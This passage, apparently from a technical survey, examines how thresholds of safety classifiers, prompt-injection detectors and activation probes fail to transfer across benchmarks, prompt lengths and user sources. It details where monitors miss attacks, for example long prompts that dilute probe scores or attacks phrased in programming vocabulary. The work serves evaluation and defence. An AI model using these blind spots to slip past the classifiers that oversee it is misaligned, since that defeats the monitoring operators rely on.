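If both classes move up by 1, the filter raises nine times as many false alarms, but a new cutoff of 3.33 fully restores the original performance. This kind of change is called threshold shift. A downward shift of 1 is easier to overlook because users see fewer false alarms, even though the filter misses most attacks. A cutoff of 1.33 would fix it. A new cutoff can also fix any other distortion that preserves the order of the scores, because every old cutoff then has an exact equivalent on the new scale.

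If the harmful mean falls to 0.5, most harmful inputs score no higher than ordinary benign ones, which is ranking collapse. At an FPR of 1%, the filter catches about 3% of attacks, and no other cutoff catches more without raising the FPR. Catching 75% again would mean flagging about 57% of benign traffic. The FPR at the old cutoff is still exactly 1%, so an operator who watched only false alarms would not notice the change.

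In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (2023), Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues trained a model to detect breast cancer in mammograms. They set the threshold on scans from one manufacturer's machine, at the point where the TPR equalled the share of healthy scans correctly classified as healthy, and then applied it to scans from three other makes of scanner. The AUC was largely preserved, but on one of the new scanners the Youden index was only 0.295 with the old threshold and rose to 0.651 after a correction.

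The correction replaces each score from the new scanner with the score at the same percentile on the old one. It needs no diagnoses, and 250 unlabelled cases were enough. It keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUC can't change, and the improvement must come from undoing threshold shift. On the other two scanners, the old threshold also upset the balance between the two error rates. The Youden index hardly moved, because one rate improved about as much as the other worsened, so reporting only the index would have hidden the problem. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that their method assumes roughly equal prevalence on both scanners and does not help if the AUC falls.

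### A test with vision-language models

The best threshold for a prompt-attack detector also differs from one dataset to another, but that alone doesn't show which failure is responsible. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested for both failures in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*. Vision-language models take images as well as text, so the same request, such as how to serve a dish, can be safe with a photograph of fresh food and unsafe with one of spoiled food.

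Researchers trained linear probes on activations from four layers of each of two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B and SmolVLM2-2.2B, using data from two benchmarks, VSCBench and MSSBench. They set each probe's threshold for a 5% FPR on one benchmark and applied it unchanged to the other. They did this in both directions for each model and layer, for a total of 16 tests.

The realised FPR was between 1.7% and 13.6% for probes that went from VSCBench to MSSBench, and between 55% and 80% in the other direction. Zhang and colleagues then reset each cutoff to the 95th percentile of the benign scores on the new benchmark, which brought the FPR to between 4.2% and 5.1% in all 16 tests. The probes still caught few unsafe requests, with a TPR of 6.4% to 14.4% averaged over the four layers, depending on the model and direction. Choosing the threshold using the test labels raised this range only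 to 6.9–14.8%. A score unrelated to harm would catch 5%. The AUC on the new benchmark was between 0.48 and 0.67, so the scores had largely stopped separating unsafe requests from benign ones.

A single rate can be misleading. With its old threshold, one Qwen probe flagged 91% of unsafe requests on VSCBench, but also 79% of safe ones. At an FPR of 5%, it caught only 13% of the unsafe requests. Another Qwen probe, transferred from VSCBench to MSSBench, had an FPR of 2.0%, well below the target, but its TPR was only 11% and its AUC was 0.61.

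A leak between training and test data complicates the comparison with probes trained directly on the new benchmark. MSSBench uses each photograph with several requests, and its labels depend only on the photograph. When Zhang and colleagues split the data by the wording of the request, 58.5% of MSSBench records shared a photograph across the split, so a probe could memorise a photograph's label in training and reuse it in testing. For Qwen, the TPR was 88.0% with this split, but 29.9% when each photograph was kept on one side. Predicting the labels required no understanding of safety, since a lookup table of image file sizes predicted every held-out label correctly.

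Zhang and colleagues compare the transferred probes with probes trained on the target benchmark, which they report as having a TPR of 34.4% to 88.9%. That range matches their results on the leaky splits. When the data are split by photograph, the probes trained on the target benchmark have a TPR of 29.9% to 41.3%. The transferred probes are still clearly worse, but the gap is much smaller than in the headline comparison.

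The finding that resetting the cutoff restored the FPR is also weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues used the same benign examples to set the cutoff and measure the result, which guaranteed an FPR near 5% for any score, even a random one. The evidence for ranking collapse doesn't depend on this step, because it consists of the AUC and the low TPR at the best possible threshold. But it comes from only two fairly small models, two benchmarks and linear probes. Zhang and colleagues did not establish the cause of the collapse or test published guard models.

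*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) reports a similar loss in detectors of unusual events in surveillance video. The detectors learn what is normal in one dataset and look for departures from it in another. Their average AUC ranged from 0.38 to 0.61 across pairs of training and test datasets. An AUC below 0.5 means that normal frames tended to score as more unusual than real anomalies. Direction mattered here too. Between two of the datasets, the AUC was 0.38 in one direction and 0.59 in the other, so a successful transfer in one direction is poor evidence that the reverse will work.

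### Telling the two failures apart

Developers need to report both the AUC and the FPR and TPR at the frozen threshold, using labelled data from the new source. In the Gaussian example, the AUC is 0.98 both when nothing has changed and when the threshold is badly misplaced, while the FPR at the old threshold is 1% both when the filter works and when its ranking has collapsed. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) likewise argues that a single result at a fixed threshold can't show whether the ranking, the meaning of the scores or only the transfer of the threshold has failed. If the AUC holds and the error rates move, a new threshold should help. If the AUC falls substantially, the classifier probably needs new training data or different features. Because AUC also averages over thresholds that no operator would use, it also helps to report the TPR after resetting the threshold to the target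 FPR.

The AUC compares every harmful input with every benign one. Some evaluations instead compare matched pairs, such as a harmful request and a harmless rewording of it. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) explains that a score can order nearly every pair correctly even when no single threshold works across pairs. Suppose the benign and harmful requests score 1 and 2 in one pair, and 11 and 12 in another. Any cutoff low enough to catch the harmful request at 2 also flags the benign request at 11. Zhang and colleagues withdrew an earlier estimate of the loss in transfer because it had subtracted an AUC from a pair-based measure.

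A fall in AUC can also come from a change in the mix of inputs. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) points out that AUC includes comparisons between groups, so it can change even if the scores and labels within each group do not. Suppose one group of users has the original scores, N(0,1) for benign prompts and N(3,1) for harmful ones, and a second group's scores are all 3 points higher. The AUC is 0.98 within each group. If both groups have the same share of harmful prompts and each supplies half the traffic, the overall AUC is 0.87, because benign prompts from the second group score as high as harmful prompts from the first. No single cutoff separates benign from harmful prompts as well as a separate cutoff for each group does, so developers should calculate the AUC by group before they retrain the classifier.

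## How much do thresholds for guard models and prompt-attack detectors move between benchmarks?

A threshold tuned on one safety benchmark can give very different error rates on another. The most detailed measurements are of prompt-attack detectors. Many public collections of these attacks exist, so a researcher can leave one out of training and test a detector on it.

### Withholding one dataset at a time

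In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 public datasets of prompt injections, jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary prompts, for a total of about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. Fomin works at Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents.

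Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model from Meta, and compared two tests. In ordinary cross-validation, every dataset supplies both training and test samples. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, he trained a probe on all the datasets except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each of the 17 datasets that remained after he merged two similar ones. The AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test. Six of the datasets provide official test splits, and the AUC on those was 0.997, so a conventional held-out test set would not have revealed the drop. With three other language models, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

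Fomin pooled the predictions for all datasets before calculating these AUCs, so the lower figure can reflect poor ranking within a dataset or scores that are generally higher in some datasets than in others. Both problems occurred. Within the datasets with both classes, the AUC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the probes flagged 0.4% of the harmless instructions in Dolly but 17.4% of the business emails in Enron.

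The share of attacks caught at 0.5 varied even more. It was 98.9% on InjecAgent, where the attacks are hidden in the output of software tools, and 42.8% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The probes caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, so the type of attack doesn't explain the difference. The results also depended on the language model behind the probe. A probe on the small model Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

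### Best cutoffs from 0.01 to 0.73

Fomin also found the cutoff with the highest F1 on each dataset that contains both classes. It was 0.01 on both BIPIA, which hides instructions in emails, code and tables, and deepset, a set of only 546 prompts, but 0.73 on jayavibhav, a set of 10,000 prompts. He used the test labels to find these cutoffs, so no developer could have set them in advance.

Part of this spread comes from prevalence, which differs widely between the datasets. BIPIA is 95.3% malicious, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.976, and a very low cutoff does well even if the scores are uninformative. The third column is an estimate of how far prevalence alone would move the best cutoff. If the probe's scores are correct probabilities when both classes are equally common, which is how Fomin weighted the classes in training, then the odds correction gives the right probabilities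 at each dataset's prevalence. By Lipton and colleagues' result, the best cutoff on that corrected scale is half the best F1, which lies between the F1 of flagging everything and 1. The third column shows this cutoff converted back to the original scale.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Best cutoff expected from prevalence alone | Best cutoff observed | F1 lost at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 95.3% | about 0.05 | 0.01 | 17 points |
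| deepset | 37.2% | 0.39–0.63 | 0.01 | 8 points |
| jayavibhav | 49.7% | 0.33–0.50 | 0.73 | under 1 point |

Prevalence explains most of the distance between 0.5 and the best cutoff on BIPIA, but it can't explain the distances on deepset and jayavibhav. The probe's scores were far too low on deepset, where keeping the default cutoff would lose 8 points of F1. They were apparently too high on jayavibhav, but F1 hardly changes there between 0.5 and 0.73, so the exact best cutoff matters little. The range of best cutoffs, from 0.01 to 0.73, therefore exaggerates how far the scores moved between benchmarks.

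The 17 points lost on BIPIA are also a poor guide to practice. The probe does poorly at separating BIPIA's few benign prompts from its attacks (AUC 0.655), and a cutoff of 0.01 would cause many false alarms in a service where attacks are rare.

### Dataset shortcuts and attempts to remove them

Of the 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones. A probe can classify prompts from these 11 datasets correctly by recognising the dataset, for instance from the layout of an email, without learning what an attack is. Fomin trained a second classifier on the same activations to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 89.1% of the time.

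To look for such shortcuts, he used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a much longer list of features, few of which are active for any one prompt. Ideally each feature corresponds to a single concept. If w_j is the weight of feature j in a classifier trained on everything, and w_j^(−i) its weight when dataset i is missing, the feature's retention is

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

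A retention near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was at most 0.5, and 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights met this definition. The count would be 7 with a limit of 0.3 and 28 with 0.7.

Removing the 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.001, because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Shortcuts are easiest to learn on datasets with a single class, but the loss also occurs on mixed datasets. On the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA, the average gap between cross-validation and the leave-one-dataset-out test was 12.5 points.

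Fomin tried seven standard fixes, with some tuning but no exhaustive search. The largest improvement came from setting the shortcut features to zero in Gemma-3-27B, a larger Google model, which raised accuracy on held-out datasets by 0.7 points. Giving small datasets more weight in training lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.0 points.

The most informative attempt was to delete the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset. This raised accuracy on one set of email attacks by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4 points, and average accuracy fell by 1.75 points. Deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to carry information about attacks too, which would explain why it is hard to remove the dataset information without losing the attack information.

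### Thresholds that change with the random seed

The best threshold can also move when the data stay the same. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three prompt-injection detectors on about 27,000 prompts. One was a simple word-frequency model, and the other two were fine-tuned from the small language models DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3. They trained each detector five times with different random seeds. After each run, they tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.002 and kept the one with the highest F1 on a validation set of about 4,000 prompts.

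The five thresholds chosen for DeBERTa were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904, yet its F1 on the ordinary test set barely varied between runs. F1 is nearly flat over a wide range of thresholds, so small chance differences decide which threshold scores highest, and we can learn almost nothing about the detector from the chosen value. A developer who copied 0.904 from one run to another would probably see little change on this test set.

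Shire and Kim then froze the thresholds and tested the detectors on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. They took 872 of these from public collections of conversations and instructions, selecting prompts about topics such as security, system prompts and the behaviour of AI models.

| Detector | Thresholds chosen | F1 on ordinary test set | FPR on the 872 prompts | Lowest such FPR at any threshold with F1 ≥ 0.95 |
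|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.518 | 0.967 | 45.1% | 24.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.112–0.664 | 0.983 | 47.1% | 27.7% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.010–0.904 | 0.988 | 32.8% | 22.6% |

A detector's FPR can depend heavily on which benign prompts a developer tests. At a cutoff of 0.5, DeBERTa flagged 1.2% of the benign prompts in the ordinary test set and 31.4% of the 872. Shire and Kim chose the topics of the 872 to provoke mistakes, so the rates on those prompts don't estimate false alarms in ordinary traffic.

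As the last column shows, no threshold for any seed brought the FPR on these prompts below 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or higher. In one DeBERTa run, 32% of a larger set of hard benign prompts scored 0.9 or higher, well within the range of real attacks. Recalibrating the scores can't help if it leaves their order unchanged. A stricter threshold can lower the FPR if the operator accepts more missed attacks. Shire and Kim used the labels of the hard prompts to find a threshold at which DistilBERT met even a 5% FPR limit, but it then caught only 79% of attacks.

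Adding training examples substantially reduced false positives only on prompts that closely resembled those examples. The larger set also included 600 harmless prompts that Shire and Kim had written. After they added 419 examples in a similar style to the training data, DeBERTa's FPR on the 600 fell from 48.1% to 0.1%. On the 872 prompts from public collections it fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%, so a developer who tested only on the 600 would have missed the remaining false positives.

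Changes of subject caused both missed attacks and false positives. At a threshold of 0.5, DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of attacks phrased in the vocabulary of programming, but nearly all of those phrased in the vocabulary of medicine, law or finance. Its false positive rate on benign legal texts averaged 25.4% and varied greatly between seeds. Lowering the threshold to catch more of the programming attacks would have flagged more of these legal texts as well.

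Shire and Kim also tested published detectors, whose default threshold is 0.5. The threshold with the highest F1 on the PIDS-Bench validation set was 0.002 for ProtectAI's detector and 0.986 for DeBERTa-PI. Switching from the default to these thresholds raised F1 by only 0.025 for the ProtectAI detector and 0.009 for DeBERTa-PI. On the full set of hard benign prompts, the ProtectAI detector's FPR rose from 21.6% to 32.2%, while DeBERTa-PI's fell from 80.4% to 69.4%, which is still too high to be usable.

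### Guard models in other languages

General guard models can have poor default thresholds too. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) tested them on 21,640 prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, some translated from English benchmarks and others written by native speakers about local customs and taboos. For two fine-tuned guard models, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and declined above it. Evaluations of such models commonly use 0.5, so they may understate how well the models can perform.

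This result is a reason to be wary of the default threshold, but it isn't a recommendation to use 0.1, because Tasawong and colleagues compared thresholds on the benchmark itself, and a low threshold tends to raise F1 when harmful items are common. Most of their data are roughly balanced between safe and harmful items, unlike the traffic of a typical chatbot. Gemma-3-it 27B, a general-purpose model they instructed to act as a guard, gave much the same results at almost any threshold, so changing the threshold did little to reduce its over-flagging.

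The ranking was also worse on some of the new material. Tasawong and colleagues measured it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which, like AUC, covers all thresholds. The area averaged about 6 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English. It was about 36 points lower on prompts that asked for culturally inappropriate content than on the translated general prompts, even when both were in English. Part of the 36-point gap may reflect the mix of labels, because this measure falls when harmful items are rarer and the cultural set contains many ambiguous prompts that the researchers counted as safe.

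### Fifteen wordings of the same instruction

Some operators build a filter by instructing a general model to label each input U for unsafe or S for safe. The score is the probability that the model's first output token is U, relative to S. The wording of the instruction is part of the classifier, so changing it can change the score of every input.

*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) tested seven vision-language models on two benchmarks, using 15 prompt wordings for the same decision with the same two labels. The standard deviation of an input's score across wordings averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark, so an input that scores 0.5 with one wording could easily score 0.3 or 0.7 with another. The models most often misclassified the inputs whose scores varied most.

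They then tested whether thresholds transfer to new data. They set thresholds for an FPR of at most 5% on training data from UnsafeBench, a collection of safe and unsafe images. They applied these unchanged to UnsafeBench's test images and to HoliSafe-Bench, which pairs images with questions. The table gives averages over the seven models.

| Score | FPR, UnsafeBench test | FPR, HoliSafe-Bench | TPR, UnsafeBench test | TPR, HoliSafe-Bench |
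|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 wordings | 6.0% | 17.4% | 29.7% | 40.7% |
| Wording with the most accurate probabilities | 5.4% | 17.4% | 17.2% | 28.9% |
| Wording with the highest TPR at the 5% target | 5.9% | 16.2% | 30.7% | 35.6% |

This design separates the two sources of error that the earlier sections described. The FPR exceeded its target by at most one point on fresh data from the same benchmark, but by 11 to 12 points on the other benchmark. The TPR rose as well, which suggests threshold shift. A higher cutoff would bring the FPR back down but lose some of the extra detections, and the models already caught well under half of the unsafe inputs.

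Calibrating the scores on UnsafeBench left the FPR on HoliSafe-Bench unchanged at 17.4% for the average of the 15 wordings. This is unsurprising, because most calibration methods stretch or compress the scale without reordering the scores, and a threshold set on the same data moves with the scale. When Weng and colleagues chose a single wording and its calibration together, the FPR was 19.5%.

Wording also affects text filters. Fomin used Llama-3.1-8B as a judge of prompt injections with four different instructions. With the plainest one, it caught 11.0% of the injections at an FPR of 1.4%. When told to act as a security analyst, it caught 93.0% at an FPR of 18.9%, and it flagged 91.1% of the benign emails in BIPIA. The judge answered only yes or no under each instruction, so there was no threshold to adjust for a result in between.

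### What stays stable: the direction of the errors

A model may keep a general tendency to flag too much or too little even when its error rates change between benchmarks. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu tested six general-purpose models and four dedicated guard models on the same items from seven benchmarks, with about 200 items per benchmark, roughly half of them harmful. The models chose whether to flag each item, so the results reflect their default decisions, without any tuned threshold.

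Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign items and missed 8% of harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B, an open model of similar size, flagged 10% of benign items but missed 54% of harmful ones. The ranking of models from strongest over-flagger to strongest under-flagger stayed the same when any one of the seven benchmarks was left out, and error rates changed very little with other random seeds. The guard models raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models and had better-calibrated scores, but several missed more of the harmful content outside their documented coverage.

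This stability concerns averages, which still have six of seven benchmarks in common after one is removed, so the order of the models would hold even if their error rates differed a lot between benchmarks. The rates did differ, and even the more balanced models flagged more benign items on XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble dangerous ones, than on the chat messages in ToxiChat. Weng and colleagues also cite Hu's finding that paraphrasing the moderation policy preserved the direction of the errors in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark but changed false-alarm rates by up to 48 percentage points. A model's tendency to over-flag therefore indicates which way to move its threshold, but gives little idea of how far.

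### A detector trained only on safe text

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports much better transfer for T3, a detector trained on about 40,000 safe English prompts and no harmful ones. T3 uses three language models to convert each new text into lists of numbers, one per model, and compares them with those of the nearest safe examples. It flags sufficiently unusual texts as possible threats. Because T3 has no list of known attacks, it might depend less on the attacks in any one dataset.

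T3 performed well on 18 benchmarks. At a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful texts, one version had an FPR of 2.0% on OffensEval and 3.5% on Davidson, two collections of offensive or hateful posts. The best competing methods had FPRs of 75.2% and 61.7%. Ganguly and colleagues also report AUCs above 0.99 on texts about programming and human resources, and little variation across more than 14 languages.

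These figures come from different thresholds, because the FPR at 95% TPR, like the TPR at 1% FPR, uses a new cutoff for each benchmark. The safe texts came from the same held-out corpus in every test, so two different FPRs imply two different cutoffs. Ganguly and colleagues did train the detector without using any benchmark's harmful examples, but their statement that thresholds are "not tuned per-benchmark" does not fit these figures.

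For these two benchmarks, the distinction makes little difference. If the safe samples were identical, the cutoff with an FPR of 3.5% would catch at least 95% of the harmful texts in both. The safe text is the weaker part of the design because it came from the same kinds of source as the training data. T3 had to distinguish hateful posts from instructions for a chatbot, so a method that only recognised the style of a social-media post would also have done well. Fomin found the same shortcut with datasets of a single class. T3 could score a harmless post as just as unusual as a hateful one, and the 2.0% and 3.5% figures don't measure how often that would happen.

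Ganguly and colleagues report 75% fewer false refusals than traditional methods on OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless prompts. This is more direct evidence about unfamiliar benign text. To show that a threshold transfers, a study would need to set it on the safe training sources and report the false positive rate on new kinds of safe text at that threshold.

### How much of the failure is disagreement about labels?

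Benchmarks define harm differently, so disagreement between their labels may explain part of the apparent failure in several of these results. Fomin's datasets put requests for dangerous information and attempts to extract a password into one malicious class. When he withheld both sets of harmful requests at once, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so the probes had learned relatively little about such requests from the other attacks. He also found that ProtectAI's detector caught none of the harmful requests, but ProtectAI built it to find prompt injections.

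The same doubt applies to the threshold test by Weng and colleagues, because UnsafeBench labels images and HoliSafe-Bench labels an image and a question together. In Hu's comparison, one of the seven benchmarks treats any description of an immoral act as something to flag, though a moderator of chatbot prompts might reasonably ignore it. Careless labelling seems a smaller problem there. Hu had two language models relabel 150 items according to each benchmark's own policy, and their labels agreed closely with the originals, with kappas of 0.87 and 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

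Cultural questions are harder, because people who apply the same rules can still disagree. Tasawong and colleagues had four annotators judge each item in one of their cultural sets, and the annotators disagreed about whether criticism of the Thai royal family was safe. Items without a clear majority received the label "sensitive", which the researchers then counted as safe for prompts and harmful for responses, a choice that directly affects the measured error rates. The three guard models they examined usually rated such items as clearly safe or clearly harmful, so an operator can't find the disputed cases simply by looking for scores near the threshold.

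Other failures have nothing to do with the definition of harm. Fomin's probes flagged routine business emails, which few people would call malicious, over 40 times as often as the instructions in Dolly. Shire and Kim measured the labelling error in the hard benign prompts of PIDS-Bench. The first author judged 197 of a sample of 200 to be clearly benign, and a second annotator, who could not see those judgments, agreed on all but one. If 1.5% of the labels are wrong, those errors can add at most about 1.5 percentage points to the false positive rates, which ranged from 33% to 47%.

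## Do thresholds on a model's internal activations hold for new kinds of input?

The probes in the earlier tests often failed when researchers moved them from one benchmark to another. In a product, users can also send prompts far longer than anything in the tuning data. Kramár and colleagues measured how such prompts affect probes for Gemini, Google's language model. Their work informed the probes Google has since put into the product.

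### Tuned on short prompts, tested on long ones

The probes are meant to detect prompts that ask for help with a cyberattack. This is hard because legitimate security work uses the same vocabulary. For example, the probes should flag a request for instructions to break into a database, but not a request to explain how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

The threshold is the value that minimizes

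Σ wᵢ × errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where each error is the FPR or the miss rate on one dataset. The weights, as before, are 50 for ordinary false alarms, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on security questions. Raising the threshold therefore pays off as long as each percentage point of FPR it removes costs fewer than ten points of missed attacks.

Kramár and colleagues tested nine kinds of input but used only short ordinary prompts and short attacks to choose the threshold, so the weight of 2 affected only the final test score. They separated non-coding from coding traffic and also kept very long prompts, made by attaching whole code repositories to a short request, out of both training and validation. The long benign prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, whereas the short attacks have fewer than 10,000.

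| Probe | Short benign flagged | Long benign flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Attention in rolling windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
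| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

The six probes performed about equally well on short prompts. With the same thresholds on long prompts, the plain attention probe missed 88% of attacks and one MultiMax probe flagged 82% of benign requests.

### Why length changes a probe's score

A probe that scores each token has to combine those scores into one score for the prompt. Suppose it averages them, and an attack takes up 100 tokens, each scoring 10 points above ordinary tokens. The attack raises the average by 1 point in a 1,000-token prompt, but by only about 0.001 points in a 900,000-token prompt.

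An attention probe takes a weighted average over tokens and learns how much weight to give each one. A token with attention score a gets a weight proportional to eᵃ. If the 100 attack tokens score 5 higher than the rest, each counts about 148 times as much as an ordinary token. Together they hold 94% of the weight in the prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 1.6% in the prompt of 900,000. To keep their 94% share in the longer prompt, they would have to score about 12 higher than the rest. Kramár and colleagues write that the attention probe flags too much on long prompts, but in their results it flagged none of the 812 benign ones and missed most of the attacks.

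MultiMax prevents surrounding code from diluting an attack's score. It has several heads, each with its own learned weights. Each head scores every token and keeps only its highest score, and the probe adds up these maxima. However, a longer prompt gives ordinary tokens more chances to score high by accident, which is the winner's curse again, with tokens in place of settings. If one ordinary token in a million scored above the cutoff, and tokens were independent, a benign prompt of 1,000 tokens would have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and one of 900,000 tokens a 59% chance. Neighbouring tokens are related, so the real increase is slower.

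Summing more maxima should make the drift larger. A MultiMax probe with 10 heads flagged 7.8% of long benign prompts, while one with 20 heads flagged 82.1%. The comparison is rough because results for this family of probes varied a lot between random seeds.

The rolling-window probe combines the two approaches by sliding a ten-token window along the prompt, taking an attention-weighted average inside each window and keeping the highest average. An attack token shares weight with only nine others, however long the prompt is. Neighbouring tokens partly offset a single odd token, while an attack usually runs over many tokens in a row. With equal weights and independent noise, averaging ten tokens would cut the noise by a factor of about three without weakening a signal that fills the window. The actual benefit is smaller because attention weights are unequal.

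The number of windows still grows with length, and the FPR rose from 0.7% to 1.2%. The window may also matter more in training than in use. A probe trained with windows but scored by the MultiMax rule flagged 1.85% of long benign prompts. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well as the new design, but made training 22 times as expensive.

### Did the threshold move, or did the ranking fail?

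Kramár and colleagues report each probe's errors at only one threshold and give no AUC for long prompts, so their main results don't distinguish between the two failures. An appendix gives a second operating point from an earlier version that gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5, which favours higher thresholds.

One probe, trained with attention but scored by the MultiMax rule, had flagged 44.0% of long benign prompts and missed no long attacks. In the stricter version it flagged 3.8% and missed 2.2%. Since the TPR can't fall as the cutoff is lowered, any single operating point sets a minimum for the AUC:

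AUC ≥ TPR × (1 − FPR)

Here the minimum is 0.978 × 0.962, or 0.94. The score still ranked long attacks above long benign prompts, so the false alarms in the main results look like threshold shift. However, the weights also affect which seed the researchers select, so the two results may come from different trained copies of the probe.

A higher threshold didn't fully solve the problem either, because the same type of probe then missed 24.1% of short attacks, up from 8.4%. Benign long prompts score higher than benign short ones, so a threshold that suits one length is wrong for the other. Separate thresholds by length could fix this, and they would be easy to apply because an operator always knows a prompt's length.

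It is harder to tell whether the attention probe failed because its threshold was too high or because it no longer ranked attacks above benign prompts. It raised no false alarms on 812 long prompts, so its threshold could clearly have been lower, but no published result shows how many attacks a lower one would have caught. A new threshold would recover the attacks only if the averages of ordinary code vary by less than the small amount an attack adds. Otherwise, differences between repositories would hide the attack and the ranking would be lost. The linear probe that averages over tokens flagged 0.9% of long attacks and 0.5% of long benign prompts, hardly better than chance. That suggests the ranking was lost, though little can be inferred about the whole ROC curve from a single point at its strict end.

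### Choosing among 100 random seeds

Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe 100 times with different random seeds and kept the copy with the lowest weighted error on the validation set. Compared with the copy ranked in the middle on validation, this lowered the test error by 0.8 points on average, but by only 0.3 points for the median type of probe. The type of probe mattered more, with a gap of nearly 4 points between the middle-ranked copies of the averaging linear probe and the best type.

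Selecting a copy on the validation set often missed the best one. For the plain attention probe, the test error was 3.8% for the median copy, 3.5% for the selected copy and 1.8% for the best of the 100. The best copy would have beaten every probe the researchers selected. Part of its lead is luck, because it was identified by its test error. But the validation set also had no long prompts, so selection couldn't favor copies that handle them well. The researchers suggest that a better mix of validation data might bring the selected copy closer to the best one.

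These summary errors give little weight to missed attacks. The published totals match the formula only if each of the five sets of attacks has a weight of 2, not the stated 5. With a weight of 5, the attention probe's test error would be 7.3% instead of 3.5%. The separate error rates are more useful to an operator who cares about long attacks, since a probe can miss nearly nine in ten of them and still have a fairly low total error.

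### A cascade with two thresholds

A cascade runs a probe first and uses a classifier that needs more compute only for doubtful prompts, as Anthropic's system does. In the Gemini version, the probe lets a prompt through if it scores at or below a lower threshold and flags it if it scores at or above an upper one. Prompts in between go to a Gemini model instructed to act as a classifier. The best combination with Gemini 2.5 Flash sent about 8% of prompts to the language model and had a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, but the error bars are wide and many overlap.

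Kramár and colleagues say they obtained the cascade results by sweeping over thresholds and plotting the outcome on the test data. They consider this harmless because they swept only one parameter. Elsewhere they say the cascade's thresholds come from the validation set, so perhaps they used the test data only to decide how many prompts to pass on.

Their argument is mostly sound as far as chance is concerned, because tuning only the cutoff causes little overfitting on a large dataset. But the weighted error depends heavily on the 812 long benign prompts, where each false alarm adds about 0.05 points. The chosen probe had ten such false alarms, which added about half a point, and its total error was only 0.6 points above Flash's. A sweep can remove a good part of that difference by placing the cutoff just above the scores of a few long benign prompts.

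The more serious objection is that a setting chosen on the test data, even one with few parameters, has already been fitted to the long prompts that the study kept out of validation. The cascade's curve therefore shows what it could achieve with well-placed thresholds, while the probe's own result uses a threshold fixed before testing. A fair comparison would also fix the cascade's thresholds and the share of prompts passed on before testing.

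### From curated prompts to real users

A probe's threshold can miss its target false positive rate (FPR) when prompts come from a new source, as well as when their length changes. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then measured the FPR on ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real chatbot users. A linear probe on Llama-2 flagged 19.8% of the benign ToxicChat prompts. MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 stored examples, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of them, depending on the language model.

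Two hundred prompts is a small sample, but sampling error alone would still leave the true FPR between about 2% and 8%. The choice of Dolly probably made the shift worse, because both detectors also used other Dolly prompts as examples of benign text and may have learned to give low scores to that style in particular.

Resetting the thresholds on real-user prompts controlled false alarms better, but it also showed that the detectors seldom caught some types of attack. Tehabsim and colleagues found cases with a high AUC and a low TPR, which happens when most attacks score above the typical benign prompt but below the highest-scoring few per cent of benign prompts. The excess false alarms in this study arose because the suitable threshold had shifted, while many of the misses arose because the detectors ranked attacks poorly at low false-positive rates.

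On new kinds of input, responses can pass a fixed threshold more or less often than intended. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes a method that edits a model's activations when a probe's response passes a threshold. The threshold was set so that 10% of responses would pass it on text from the Pile, a large collection used to train language models. The rate held on fresh text from the Pile, but was 3.8% on answers full of numbers and 12.7% on chat instructions. These rates show how often responses passed the threshold, not how often the probe was wrong, since nobody had labelled which passages the model had memorized.

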